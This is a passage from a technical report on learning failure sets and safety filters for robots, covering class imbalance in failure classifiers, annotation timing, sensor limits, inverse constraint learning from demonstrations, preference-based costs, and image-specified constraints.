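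As an example, take a latent state with 40 images, of which 8 show a spill. The dataset has 100 failed and 900 safe images. Someone then adds 800 images of a different failure, such as a crushed bag, and none of them share this latent state. With δ = 1, the losses at the state are:

| | Before, 10% failures | After, 50% failures |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the output is +1 (safe) | 2 × 8/100 = 0.16 | 2 × 8/900 = 0.018 |
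| Loss if the output is −1 (failed) | 2 × 32/900 = 0.071 | 2 × 32/900 = 0.071 |
| Better output | −1 (failed) | +1 (safe) |

Adding the images of crushed bags removed the warning about a possible spill, even though the images and labels at that state stayed the same. Adding harmless recordings of an empty table lowers p, which makes the classifier more cautious about mixed states elsewhere. Duplicating every failed image changes nothing, because n_fail and N_fail grow by the same factor.

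A threshold of 10 per cent makes sense if a missed failure is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and a threshold of 50 per cent if they are equally bad. The designer of a safety filter might well choose nine to one. But with this loss, the ratio depends on what the robot happened to record. For the candy bag, suppose all 1,300 recordings were equally long, candy fell only in the 150 deliberate spills, and each spill began halfway through the recording. About 6 per cent of the images would then show a failure, and the threshold would be 6 per cent. If the 1,000 runs with random commands had also been deliberate spills, the threshold would have been 44 per cent.

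*Long-Tail Temporal Action Segmentation with Group-wise Temporal Logit Adjustment* (2024) explains that the best classifier for a class-averaged error depends on how common each class is. With two classes, correcting for class frequency is equivalent to moving the decision threshold, as *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) points out. A designer can get a particular threshold by weighting the sum over failed images.

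The same rule applies when annotators disagree. If three in ten people would call an image failed, the classifier labels it failed when 10 per cent of the dataset is failures and safe when half of it is. The output doesn't show the disagreement, because in the first dataset a state with 11 per cent failed labels can get the same −δ as a state with only failed labels. The rule assumes that the network's output at each latent state can be set independently. In a real network, outputs at neighbouring states depend on each other, so the network follows the rule only roughly.

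### Marking the start of a failure

People can time sharp events precisely. For *RoboInF* (2026), one annotator marked 24 contact events twice, at least a day apart, and the two timings differed by 0.052 seconds on average. This is less than one frame of the candy recordings, which run at 15 frames per second. In *ProTracer* (Dong, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues, 2026), six annotators timed the start of robot failures. Their timings differed by 0.05 seconds on average, and 99.6 per cent of the differences were within half a second.

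The six annotators had a written rule for each of ten kinds of failure, and they could inspect the robot's gripper and arm signals alongside the video. Annotators agreed less in *RoboGaze*, where the time spans two people marked for the same event overlapped by 61 per cent of their combined length.

The choice of which event marks the start of a failure can matter far more than how precisely that event is timed. In an example from Dong and colleagues, a gripper lets go too early at 13.7 seconds, while the scene still looks normal, and the spill becomes visible only at 16.4 seconds, about 40 frames later at 15 frames per second. They mark the release as the start of the failure. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) likewise uses the earliest observable deviation rather than the settled result. A failure set, however, should start at the spill.

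Marking a failure early does no harm in principle if the failure was already unavoidable. If annotators labelled exactly the unsafe set as failed, the undiscounted backup would return the same set, because from any state outside it the robot can stay outside forever. The computed unsafe set becomes too large only if the labels include states from which the robot could still have prevented the failure.

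The rule that Dong and colleagues use can include such states because it depends on what the robot did next. If an arm misses an object and moves on without it, that moment counts as the start of a failure only if the arm never succeeds on a later try. Two nearly identical images can therefore get opposite labels, and how the classifier labels them then depends on the share of failures in the dataset. The rule suits its purpose of diagnosing failed attempts afterwards, but it doesn't define a failure set.

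Suppose the first Skittle lands at frame 100 but the annotator marks frame 105, a third of a second late. Frames 100 to 104 are then wrongly labelled "safe". If all the candy lands at once and stays put, these five frames look like the ones that follow. In a recording that runs for 45 frames after the spill, 40 of the 45 similar images (89 per cent) are still correctly labelled as failures. The classifier will therefore still classify all 45 as failures, unless the dataset consists almost entirely of failures.

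If the candy is still rolling in those five frames, the classifier may learn that only candy at rest is a failure. This shrinks the failure set, but the exact unsafe set stays the same because the rolling candy will come to rest on the table whatever the robot does. A discounted warning, however, starts five steps later. With γ = 0.99 and margins of +1 and −1, it starts 63 steps before the spill instead of 68.

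A late mark does more harm when a spill grows gradually. Suppose one piece falls first and the rest follow eight frames later. The late mark then labels five of the eight images of a single fallen piece as safe, so only 38 per cent of them are labelled as failures. The classifier still treats a single fallen piece as a failure if failures make up 10 per cent of the dataset, but as safe if they make up half. If the robot can keep the remaining candy in the bag by levelling the bag, the value of that state also becomes positive, and the filter will allow small spills.

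A brief failure can disappear from the labels if its start is marked too late. For example, if a robot's hand touches a forbidden bowl for four frames and the start is marked five frames late, the classifier has no failed frame to learn from.

Some failures have no clear first frame. *FailPoint-X* therefore has annotators mark an interval, usually of 10 to 40 frames, and widen it when they are unsure. It has a separate flag for a robot that is stuck or circling. Someone training a failure classifier could leave out the frames inside the interval, so that doubtful images don't count for either class. *WorldGuide* (2026) instead instructs a vision-language model to give exactly one failure time for each object, to a tenth of a second, and to make a best estimate if the moment is mildly ambiguous. The answer therefore looks equally precise whether or not the video was clear.

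### Heat in an ordinary camera image

Better labels can't help if the filter's sensors don't record the failure. In an experiment from *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate. The wax had to stay at or below 72 °C, and the task policy kept the pan where it was. The labels came automatically from the wax's average brightness in infrared images. One filter received both infrared and colour images, and another received only colour images. Both learned from 180 recordings in which a person moved the pan up and down.

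The filter with both cameras lifted the pan in all 20 trials, while the filter with only the colour camera lifted it in 3 of 20. In the other 17, its fallback policy left the pan on the hotplate.

To detect such a problem in advance, the study estimates how much of the uncertainty about the label an image removes:

I(Y; X) / H(Y) = 1 − H(Y | X) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the entropy of the label Y, a measure of how uncertain the label is before anyone looks at the image X. H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. The ratio is 0 if the image contains no information about the label and 1 if it fully determines the label. Since H(Y | X) is hard to compute directly, a simple linear classifier predicts the label from the encoder's output, and its average prediction loss is used instead. A better classifier might predict the label more accurately, so this estimate of the ratio is a lower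 bound.

The ratio was 0.22 for the colour images, 0.80 for the infrared images and 0.85 for both together. Plain accuracy differed much less, at 87 per cent for colour and 97 per cent for infrared. Balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50 per cent, was 63 per cent for colour and 98 per cent for infrared. This simpler measure shows the problem about as clearly as the ratio, although the study presents the ratio as the sharper test.

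The proposed remedy uses the infrared camera only during training. The world model receives colour images but must reconstruct both the colour and the infrared image from its latent state. The table gives the wax's brightness in the infrared image when each filter intervened. The failure limit is 0.75.

| Input to the filter | Images reconstructed in training | Pan lifted | Brightness at intervention |
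|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Colour | 3 of 20 | 0.59 ± 0.30 |
| Colour and infrared | Colour and infrared | 20 of 20 | 0.70 ± 0.07 |
| Colour | Colour and infrared | 20 of 20 | 0.52 ± 0.21 |

With the remedy, the filter always lifted the pan but did not learn when to lift it. On average it acted earlier than the filter with both cameras, and at much more variable temperatures. The remedy could not add information to the colour images, and the ratio for its encoder was only 0.15. The study does not show whether the benefit came from better latent states or from better predictions of what lifting the pan does. To heat something close to its limit, the robot would still need a heat sensor.

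A simulation in the same study shows how a filter can go wrong without such a sensor. A vehicle warms up inside a hot region and must leave before it overheats. In the colour images, an overheated vehicle looks burnt only after it has left the region. The fallback policy trained on these images learned to stop inside, where the images cannot show overheating, even though the colour classifier mistook failures for safe states in only 1.3 per cent of all test states. When infrared images were added, the policy accelerated out of the region in time.

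### How much caution an encoder forces on the filter

No encoder can recover heat from an image that doesn't contain it. An encoder can also discard something plainly visible, such as the block in the maze that a simulated ball had to cross. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* uses recorded actions labelled as safe or hazardous to measure the effect of this missing information.

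Two recordings almost never have exactly the same latent state, so the method groups similar latent states and similar actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe actions that lie in a cell with at least one hazardous action. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts none of the recorded hazards must refuse every such cell, including the safe actions in it. It can accept all other safe actions, so the overlap is the smallest share of safe actions that such a filter can refuse.

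For example, suppose cell A contains 50 safe actions, cell B 30 safe actions and 1 hazard, and cell C 20 safe actions and 10 hazards. The filter must refuse B and C, so the overlap is 50 per cent. A classifier trained with the class-averaged hinge loss would accept B and refuse C, because hazards are 3 per cent of B and 33 per cent of C, compared with 10 per cent of all the data. It would refuse only 20 per cent of the safe actions but miss one of the 11 hazards.

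For the three maze filters, which differ in where the safety labels enter, the study divided the latent states into 100 groups and the actions into 9. It also tested 600 pairs of scenes with the same ball, speed and action, where only the block's position determined whether the action was hazardous.

| Where the labels enter | Overlap | Scene pairs told apart | Block hazards accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
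| Classifier on an unchanged world model | 96–97% | 0% | 15.3% |
| Joint training with the world model | 94–96% | 10% | 11.6% |
| Separate encoder | 44–46% | 86% | 2.9% |

The classifier on the unchanged world model gave the same answer for both scenes of every pair, rejecting the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in the other 116. The separate encoder's latent state has only 20 numbers, compared with 192 for the world model, so its advantage doesn't come from size.

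The last column counts only hazards that the block caused. Each filter accepted about 2 per cent of all hazards, but two accepted more than 11 per cent of those caused by the block. A filter with a low average error rate can therefore still fail to protect the robot from a particular obstacle that the encoder has dropped.

The overlap depends heavily on the size of the cells. When the latent states were grouped into 200 cells instead of 100, it fell to 84–86 per cent for the unchanged world model and 37 per cent for the separate encoder. The overlap is therefore useful for comparing encoders on the same data, but not as an absolute measure of caution. It is also sensitive to wrong labels, because one false alarm is enough to make a whole cell count as mixed. It doesn't show why a cell is mixed, either. If annotators disagree about identical images, the cell stays mixed with any encoder, so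 training a separate one won't help.

A trained filter can make different decisions within the same cell, so the overlap doesn't determine how many safe actions it refuses. A classifier that received the full state, which contains all the information it needs about the block, refused 26 per cent of the safe actions at the same threshold setting, compared with 16 per cent for the separate encoder. Some of the difference between the filters must therefore come from how easily a small classifier can learn from each representation, not only from what information the encoder kept.

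## Can the failure set be learned from demonstrations or preferences?

Demonstrations can reveal a failure even if they never show it and nobody has labelled it. Suppose a person always lifts the bag of candy slowly, although a quick yank would finish the task sooner. If the person wants to finish quickly, the yank must lead to something worse than a delay. Inverse constraint learning automates this reasoning, inferring what an expert avoids from demonstrations that contain no failures.

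The learner must also know what reward the expert was pursuing and what else the expert could have done. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) learn constraints by forbidding highly rewarding behaviour that the expert could have chosen but didn't. They warn that this problem is ill-posed and typically yields a constraint that forbids everything the expert did not do. They therefore use demonstrations of many tasks that share the same constraint. For example, a kitchen robot shouldn't break a plate whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table, and demonstrations of both tasks cover more safe states than demonstrations of either one alone.

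### Labelling cells with cheaper trajectories

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, divide the space into cells and mark each one safe or unsafe. They assume that the robot's dynamics, its control limits and the cost of each trajectory are known. For each demonstration, they sample other trajectories that reach the same goal at a lower cost. The expert would have preferred any of these if it were safe, so each must cross at least one unsafe cell. With O(z) = 1 for an unsafe cell and 0 for a safe one, an integer program looks for labels that satisfy

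Σ O(z) = 0 over the cells of each demonstration

Σ O(z) ≥ 1 over the cells of each cheaper trajectory

Suppose an expert takes a detour through cells 1, 2, 6, 7, 4 and 5, and a shorter trajectory runs straight through cells 1 to 5. The demonstration shows that 1, 2, 4 and 5 are safe, so cell 3 must be unsafe. If the shorter trajectory also crossed cell 8, which the expert didn't visit, the program couldn't determine whether 3, 8 or both were unsafe.

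A cell is certain to be unsafe only if every consistent labelling marks it unsafe. The true failure set is one of these labellings, so it contains every such cell. Chou and colleagues recover these cells as the guaranteed subset of the constraint. This subset includes no safe cells, but it can miss many failures, and for a robot with many options, missing a failure is more dangerous than a false alarm.

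The method can allow for imperfect experts if their imperfection has a known limit. Suppose a demonstration has a cost of 12, and this is at most 20 per cent above the cost of the best safe trajectory. The best safe trajectory then has a cost of at least 10, so only trajectories with costs below 10 must be unsafe. Those with costs between 10 and 12 could be safe or unsafe, so the program identifies fewer cells. If the expert is worse than the assumed limit, the method can classify a safe, lower-cost trajectory as unsafe.

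If a demonstration enters a failed cell, the program marks that cell as safe. If no other cell can account for a trajectory with a lower objective value being unsafe, the program has no solution, which at least exposes the mistake. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025) also treats simulated trajectories with lower objective values as violations, but uses them to fit the parameters of a constraint instead of labelling cells.

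### Finding the likeliest constraint

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that experts usually choose good trajectories but sometimes choose worse ones. If C is the set of forbidden states, a trajectory ξ with total reward R(ξ) has probability

P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z_C if ξ avoids C, and 0 otherwise

Z_C is the sum of exp(R) over all trajectories that avoid C. Forbidding a state removes trajectories from this sum and makes the remaining ones more likely. The best constraint therefore removes as much probability as possible without ruling out any demonstration.

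For example, suppose three routes have rewards of 3, 2 and 1, and an expert takes the middle one five times.

| Forbidden routes | Probability of the middle route | Likelihood of all five demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 0.0009 |
| Reward 1 | 0.27 | 0.0014 |
| Reward 3 | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| Rewards 1 and 3 | 1 | 1 |

Forbidding the best route explains most of the expert's behaviour, but also forbidding the worst route makes the demonstrations still more likely, even though the expert had little reason to take it. Maximising likelihood alone therefore leads to the excessive caution that Kim and colleagues describe. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that Scobee and Sastry start with an empty constraint set and repeatedly add the state and action that raise the likelihood most. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024)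 explains that adding a term that trades likelihood against the size of the constraint set can stop this process early.

Scobee and Sastry tested their method on simulated behaviour and on recordings of people walking around an obstacle. Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021) extended it to continuous motion in *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference*. They divided the states of a simulated pendulum into 100 cells and inferred which one was forbidden from 65 demonstrations.

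The method tolerates clumsy experts better than experts who break the rule. If even one demonstration enters a candidate set, that set has a likelihood of zero, however well it explains the others, so a single bad recording can rule out the true constraint. Clumsiness has a milder effect, but Stocking and colleagues point out that a larger region can "explain away" more of it, so they recommend comparing candidate regions of equal size.

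### A game between a policy and a constraint

Cells become impractical when the state has many dimensions. Kim and colleagues instead set up a game between two learners. One trains policies that collect as much reward as the current constraint allows, and the other looks for a constraint that penalises those policies but not the expert.

Let J(π, f) be the expected total of a function f along the trajectories of policy π. Let r_k be the reward for task k, and let c be a cost that is high where the constraint player suspects a failure, which is the opposite sign to a margin. The inner objective trains a policy for each task:

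π_k = argmax over π of J(π, r_k), subject to J(π, c) ≤ b

where b is a small allowance. The outer objective then updates the constraint:

c = argmax over c of the average of J(π_k, c) − J(π_k^E, c)

Here π_k^E is the expert's policy, and the average runs over all tasks and all policies learned so far. In the first round nothing is forbidden, so the policies take every shortcut. The constraint player then assigns a high cost to the states that they visit but the expert doesn't, so the next policies have to take other routes.

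In practice, the outer step trains a classifier to distinguish states the policies visit from states the expert visits. This resembles training a failure classifier on labelled images, except that nobody has checked whether the "failed" examples are failures. They are only states that a policy trained to maximize reward visited more often than the expert did. The inner step also takes a lot of computation, because it requires reinforcement learning for every task in every round.

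### Why safe demonstrations reveal the unsafe set

Qadri and colleagues prove that an ideal version of this game recovers the unsafe set U, not the failure set F. The four-state chain from the first section shows why. Its failure set is {D}, the candy on the table, and C is the bag just after a yank. C leads only to D, so an expert who avoids D must also avoid C. An expert told to avoid both would behave the same way, so no number of safe demonstrations can distinguish {D} from {C, D}.

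This holds for any robot, by their lemma. A policy that avoids F can never enter U, because every trajectory from U ends in F. Conversely, a policy that avoids U also avoids F, because F lies inside U. The two constraints therefore allow the same policies, and the same policy earns the most reward under both.

Scobee and Sastry's likelihood has the same ambiguity if the trajectories are long enough to reach the failure. Forbidding C, D or both rules out the same trajectories from A and B. Penalising the size of the forbidden set would favour forbidding a single state, but would not distinguish C from D.

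The lemma shows that F and U are indistinguishable, and a second argument shows why the game settles on U. Let ρ_L(s) be how often the unconstrained learner visits state s, and let ρ_E(s) be how often the expert does. The best classifier for telling their states apart outputs

c(s) = log(ρ_L(s) / ρ_E(s))

The theorem assumes that the expert and the learner both act with some randomness, so without a constraint the learner visits every state at least occasionally. The expert never enters the unsafe set U, so ρ_E is zero there and the cost c is infinite. If the expert visits every state outside U, c is finite in those states, and the states with infinite cost are exactly U.

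### Does the expert visit every safe state?

Real experts don't visit every safe state. If no demonstration passes through a safe state, its ratio is infinite too, and the classifier treats it like a failure. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that full coverage is hard to guarantee with one task and suggest combining demonstrations from many tasks. This helps, but gaps remain. If each demonstration has a 1 per cent chance of passing through a particular region, the probability that 200 independent demonstrations all miss it is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent.

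The gaps are also likely to be concentrated at the edge of the unsafe set, where a filter has to decide whether to intervene. A careful driver keeps well away from states in which only an immediate full turn could prevent a crash, although these states are safe. The learned unsafe set will therefore tend to be too large at its boundary, even if the demonstrations cover the open road well.

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses the theorem to train a barrier function and has the same problem. The method assumes the expert follows a known reference controller except where safety requires a correction. If the expert departs from that controller for another reason, the safe states the expert leaves unvisited become part of the learned constraint.

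In theory, a single demonstration that enters the failure set makes the ratio finite there and removes that state from the learned set. A trained classifier is less fragile because its output is bounded and it uses a finite threshold. One bad run among 200 changes the ratio only slightly if the learner visits the state often. But with a finite threshold, a safe shortcut may also count as unsafe just because the expert rarely used it.

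### An agile car and a sluggish one

Qadri and colleagues tested the theorem on two simulated cars that had to drive around a circular obstacle of radius 1. Both had a nominal speed of 0.6. The more agile car could change its speed by up to 1.5 in either direction and turn at up to 1.5 radians per second. The other car's limits were both 0.7. A disturbance could push either car at up to 0.6 along each axis.

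The two unsafe sets differ because the cars have different maximum reverse speeds. When the agile car faces the obstacle, it can reverse at 0.9, which is faster than the disturbance can push it (at most about 0.85). The other car can reverse at only 0.1, so a strong enough disturbance can push it into the obstacle before it has time to turn away.

For each car, expert policies trained by reinforcement learning, with the obstacle's location given, supplied about 200 demonstrations with different starting points and goals. The game then ran for five rounds using only those demonstrations. Qadri and colleagues separately computed the true unsafe sets on a grid of 200 × 200 × 200 states. The learned sets resembled the true ones, and in both the less agile car had the larger set. They attribute the remaining errors to parts of the state space that few demonstrations reached. They did not use more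 demonstrations because training a policy for every task took too much computation.

The agile car's unsafe set nearly matched the obstacle itself. Qadri and colleagues think this is why earlier studies, which often used agile systems, seemed to recover the failure set. Their own test supports the theorem under favourable conditions, with only three state variables and experts that acted randomly, as the theorem assumes. It doesn't show how well 200 human demonstrations would cover the states of an arm holding a bag.

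### Using the learned set in a safety backup

If the demonstrations come from the same robot and the learned unsafe set U is exact, treating U as a failure set does no harm, because the backup returns U again, as the previous section explained. Starting from U also stops the discount from making the warning depend on how many steps ahead the failure lies. With a margin of −1 throughout U and +1 elsewhere, every state in U has a value of −1 and every other state has a value of +1, whatever the discount factor. If U is not exact, the backup still spreads any false alarms.

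Using a set learned from one robot on another can make the filter too cautious. Suppose two cars drive towards a wall at 10 metres per second. One can brake at 10 metres per second squared and needs 5 metres to stop. The other can brake only half as hard and needs 10 metres. If the car with strong brakes uses the set learned from the other, it has to stay 10 metres away at that speed, although 5 would be enough. In a narrow space, that set could leave it with no permitted route.

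The opposite transfer is exact if the designer runs the backup again for the new car. The car with weak brakes can stop before the wall from 10 metres or more. While it slows down, it has at least as much room as the other car would need at the same speed, so it never enters the borrowed set. If it starts any closer, it hits the wall whatever it does, so the backup returns the correct limit of 10 metres. Without a new backup, the filter would let the car with weak brakes come within 5 metres of the wall at full speed.

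The same reasoning applies to any borrowed set that contains F and lies inside the new robot's own unsafe set.

| Set learned from | Used on | Result after a new backup |
|---|---|---|
| Any robot | The same robot | Exact |
| Fully agile robot | Less agile robot | Exact |
| Moderately agile robot | Less agile robot | Exact |
| Less agile robot | More agile robot | Too cautious |

Qadri and colleagues classify the transfer in the third row as too cautious. But they assume that a more agile robot's unsafe set lies inside a less agile one's, and under that assumption the transfer is exact.

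They propose recovering the failure set itself by collecting demonstrations from robots with different dynamics, learning a set from each, and keeping only the states that all the sets share. Under this report's sign convention, this means taking the largest of the learned margins at each state. They leave testing this to future work.

Whether the proposal helps depends on how the robots differ. If their sets are nested, the intersection is the most agile robot's set, so in theory adding less agile robots doesn't change it. In practice, adding them would remove false alarms that occur in only some of the learned sets. It would also increase missed failures, because the intersection leaves out any state that even one set misses. If five learned sets each have an independent 2 per cent chance of missing a failed state, the intersection has an almost 10 per cent chance of missing it.

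### Inventing violations from safe data

The game needs a simulator or a robot on which the learner can try out shortcuts. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) avoids this with Counterfactual KKT, which learns a model of the robot from safe demonstrations and uses it to generate examples of violations. Starting from a demonstrated state, the method randomly changes the expert's next 24 actions. It treats the changed run as a violation if the model predicts more reward for it than for the expert's own actions, including an estimate of the reward after the 24 steps.

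The justification is a proof by contradiction. Suppose that the expert's trajectory is the best safe one and that all predictions are exact. If a run with higher reward broke no rule, the robot could follow it for 24 steps and then continue in the best safe way. That trajectory would be safe and better than the best safe one, which is impossible. So the run must contain at least one violation.

The proof doesn't show which step is the violation, and the training loss raises the average cost of the whole run. Zhang and colleagues checked the invented runs on five simulated walking and running tasks. Between 92 and 100 per cent of the runs contained a real violation, depending on the task, but only 75 to 100 per cent of the states in them were violations. In a task that limited the robot's position, no run broke the limit at its first step, and 83 per cent broke it at their last step.

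The classifier may also learn part of the unsafe set from the runs. The proof assigns an infinitely bad future to a run that ends in a state from which failure is unavoidable, so an exact comparison would never keep such a run. The estimate used in practice is trained only on the expert's rewards, which include none from such states, so the comparison can keep a run that is bound to fail but hasn't failed yet.

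The other part of the method uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which the best solution to a constrained problem satisfies. If a small change to the expert's action would increase the reward, some constraint must be preventing that change, and the expert must be exactly on the boundary of that constraint. A second loss penalises learned constraints for which the demonstrations don't satisfy the KKT conditions.

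Zhang and colleagues trained constraints with each part alone and with both. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen violation gets a higher cost than a randomly chosen safe state, so guessing scores 0.5. The last column is the average difference between the shares of recorded states that the learned and true constraints accept.

| Training signal | Mean AUC | Error in the share accepted |
|---|---|---|
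| Invented violations only | 0.78 | 53 percentage points |
| KKT conditions only | 0.56 | 23 percentage points |
| Both | 0.75 | 12 percentage points |

When trained only on invented violations, the classifier ranked states best but rejected every recorded state in all five tasks, so a safety backup would have treated every state as unsafe. Adding the KKT conditions corrected the zero level. Even with both the invented violations and the KKT conditions, the AUC was only about 0.6 in two tasks, so the learned cost would be a poor margin function there.

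In four simulated mazes, the method found the forbidden areas more accurately than ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from recordings that may contain violations. The overlap between the learned and true areas, divided by their combined area, averaged 0.71 for the method and 0.43 for ICSDICE. For this comparison, Zhang and colleagues marked the worst-scoring 15 per cent of positions as unsafe for every method, so it doesn't test whether the methods set the zero level correctly.

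In the five walking and running tasks, policies trained with the new constraints had 35 to 97 per cent fewer violations than those trained with ICSDICE. In one task, violating steps fell from 82 to 15 per 1,000. The constraint learner used only safe demonstrations, but the final policies also learned from 200,000 other recorded steps, including some violations. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the whole process can work without unsafe data.

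Suboptimal demonstrations weaken the central inference, because a run with a higher reward may simply be better driving. In a simpler test, the form of the constraint was known and the method had to find only one number. Two simulated robots were not allowed to go below a position of −3. The method recovered a limit of −2.98 for one robot and −2.05 for the other, which wrongly forbids almost a third of the permitted distance from zero. Zhang and colleagues link this error to demonstrations that satisfied the optimality conditions less well.

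### Avoiding unfamiliar states without learning a constraint

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) introduces SafeQIL, a method that discourages a policy from leaving familiar states for a large but uncertain reward. It doesn't try to recover a failure set. SafeQIL trains a network to estimate how likely a state is to come from the demonstrations. In unfamiliar states, it caps the predicted value of every action at that of a similar demonstrated state.

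A human gave 40 demonstrations of each of four simulated tasks in which a robot had to reach places, press buttons or push an object. The demonstrator never broke a safety rule. The table compares SafeQIL with the same reinforcement learning algorithm without any safety information.

| Task | Safety cost, unconstrained | Safety cost, SafeQIL | Reward, unconstrained | Reward, SafeQIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
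| Reach a goal | 49 | 34 | 27.5 | 5.3 |
| Circle inside a boundary | 392 | 29 | 58.8 | 27.1 |
| Press buttons | 299 | 70 | 19.5 | −3.8 |
| Push an object | 245 | 57 | 1.5 | −0.6 |

SafeQIL reduced the safety cost by 30 to 92 per cent, but the reward became negative in two tasks. Its familiarity score can't replace a failure set, because it doesn't distinguish a dangerous state from a harmless one that nobody demonstrated. Papadopoulos and Vouros also tested methods that do infer a constraint. In the goal task, the method from *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* had a safety cost of 63 with one group of settings and 43 with another. The second figure varied widely between training runs, and the reward fell slightly below zero.

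When Papadopoulos and Vouros increased the number of demonstrations in the goal and pushing tasks from 40 to 80, 160 and 320, nearly all the methods generally got worse. With 320 demonstrations of the goal task, SafeQIL's pessimistic cost estimate, which adds one standard deviation to the mean, was slightly above that of the unconstrained algorithm. They suggest that the demonstrator's strategy drifted between recording sessions, so similar states were paired with conflicting actions. The theorem by Qadri and colleagues requires broad coverage, but this result suggests that inconsistent human demonstrations can cancel out the benefit of collecting more.

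### Learning from preferences between runs

People can also compare two recorded runs and say which is safer. The usual way to learn from such answers is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each run τ a cost C(τ) and assumes that

P(run 1 is preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(C(τ₁) − C(τ₂)))

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) shows that a model can rank runs correctly and still underestimate the danger. Suppose 90 runs have a cost of 10 and another 10 have a cost of 130, because one collision led to many more. The average is 22, which exceeds a limit of 20. A model that assigns 10 to the good runs and 40 to the bad ones ranks them correctly, but its average is only 13, so the policy appears safe.

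To correct this, they also ask whether each run was safe and change the loss for the unsafe ones so that it encourages a cost above a positive number δ, rather than just above zero. This pushes unsafe runs further from the limit. The table gives the true average costs in three simulated navigation tasks.

| Task | Limit | Trained on the true cost | Standard model | With the new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
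| Reach a goal | 20 | 20.7 | 27.0 | 18.5 |
| Push an object | 35 | 36.2 | 41.9 | 34.9 |
| Press buttons | 40 | 38.3 | 50.8 | 37.5 |

These limits allow a certain number of collisions per run, whereas a failure set allows none. The learned cost is a sum over the whole run, so it doesn't have to identify the state where a failure happened. To learn a margin for the safety backup, the model would have to score each run by its lowest margin, so that a run counts as safe only if every state in it is safe. Li and colleagues don't test this version.

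They also do not test human errors. In these tasks, a program that knew the true costs answered all 20,000 queries, and they state that their method assumes feedback without noise or inconsistencies. Reversed answers would shrink the learned cost differences. If 10 per cent of the answers comparing two kinds of run are wrong, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model has a cost difference of ln 9, or about 2.2, however much worse one kind really is. Wrong answers could therefore cause the same underestimation of costs that the new loss is meant to correct.

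## Can a failure be specified at run time by an image or a sentence?

Every method so far learns one fixed failure set, but what counts as a failure can change with the user and the room. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of one person who wants a cleaning robot to stay off a workout mat and another who wants to protect an expensive rug. A robot that maps its surroundings by shape alone can't tell a rug from free floor, so someone has to point it out. In *AnySafe*, an arm sweeping a table must keep objects out of a region in one scenario and collect them there in another.

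Retraining the safety value function V for each new failure set is slow. Training a single filter took three to five days on one graphics processor in Tabbara and colleagues' 2026 work on language-conditioned filters. Training a filter for each possible failure and running several at once isn't an exact substitute for retraining on the combined failure set. If V₁ and V₂ are the values for avoiding two obstacles separately, the value for avoiding both is at most min{V₁, V₂}, and it can be lower. For example, a robot may be able to avoid the left obstacle by steering right and the right one by steering left, yet be bound to hit one of them.

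### An image of what to avoid

*AnySafe* makes the failure an input to the value function. The user supplies a photograph of an unwanted outcome, such as objects lying in a forbidden part of the table. The world model's encoder turns it into a latent state z_c, and every state that is similar enough to z_c counts as failed. To measure similarity, a small network called the projector, written p, maps each latent state to a shorter vector. The cosine similarity of two such vectors is

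sim(z, z_c) = p(z) · p(z_c) / (‖p(z)‖ ‖p(z_c)‖)

It is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. With a similarity threshold θ, the margin is

ℓ(z; z_c) = θ − sim(z, z_c)

The projector learns from pairs of images with a known similarity score. For two images of the simulated car taken d metres apart, the score is 1 − d²/√2, with a lower limit of −1. A projector that reproduced these scores exactly would need θ = 0.82 for a failure region of radius 0.5 metres and θ = 0.94 for one of radius 0.3 metres. Because a trained projector makes errors, conformal calibration on held-out pairs sets θ. For the car, two images taken within 0.5 metres of each other count as the same failure, and θ is low enough that a new pair of this kind scores above θ with a probability of at least 99.5 per cent.

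Changing θ doesn't require retraining, because adding a constant to every margin adds the same constant to both terms of the discounted backup, and so to V. The filter can therefore learn V with −sim as its margin and compare V with −θ at run time.

During training, the algorithm draws a random image from the world model's recordings, treats it as the constraint and runs the backup in imagination. It repeats this with many images, so the value function V(z; z_c) and the fallback policy learn to depend on both the constraint and the current state.

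The car experiment used 50 constraint images and compared each learned V with a grid solution. The last column of the table gives the share of 250 safe starting positions from which the fallback policy avoided the failure region.

| Margin | Constraint | Unsafe states classed as safe | Safe states classed as unsafe | Safe starts kept safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure classifier | One, fixed | 4.1% | 2.9% | 90.8% |
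| Similarity | One, fixed | 8.0% | 2.8% | 90.4% |
| Similarity | Any image | 8.2% | 3.4% | 92.4% |
| Similarity, no projector | Any image | 48.0% | 0.9% | 83.6% |

Accepting any image barely reduced performance, as the second and third rows show. Replacing the classifier with a similarity score reduced it more, because the filter then missed about twice as many unsafe states. The filters with a fixed constraint had only one obstacle, in the centre, so small differences may come from its position. The filter can still miss 8 per cent of unsafe states because the 99.5 per cent target applies to the margin, not to the learned V.

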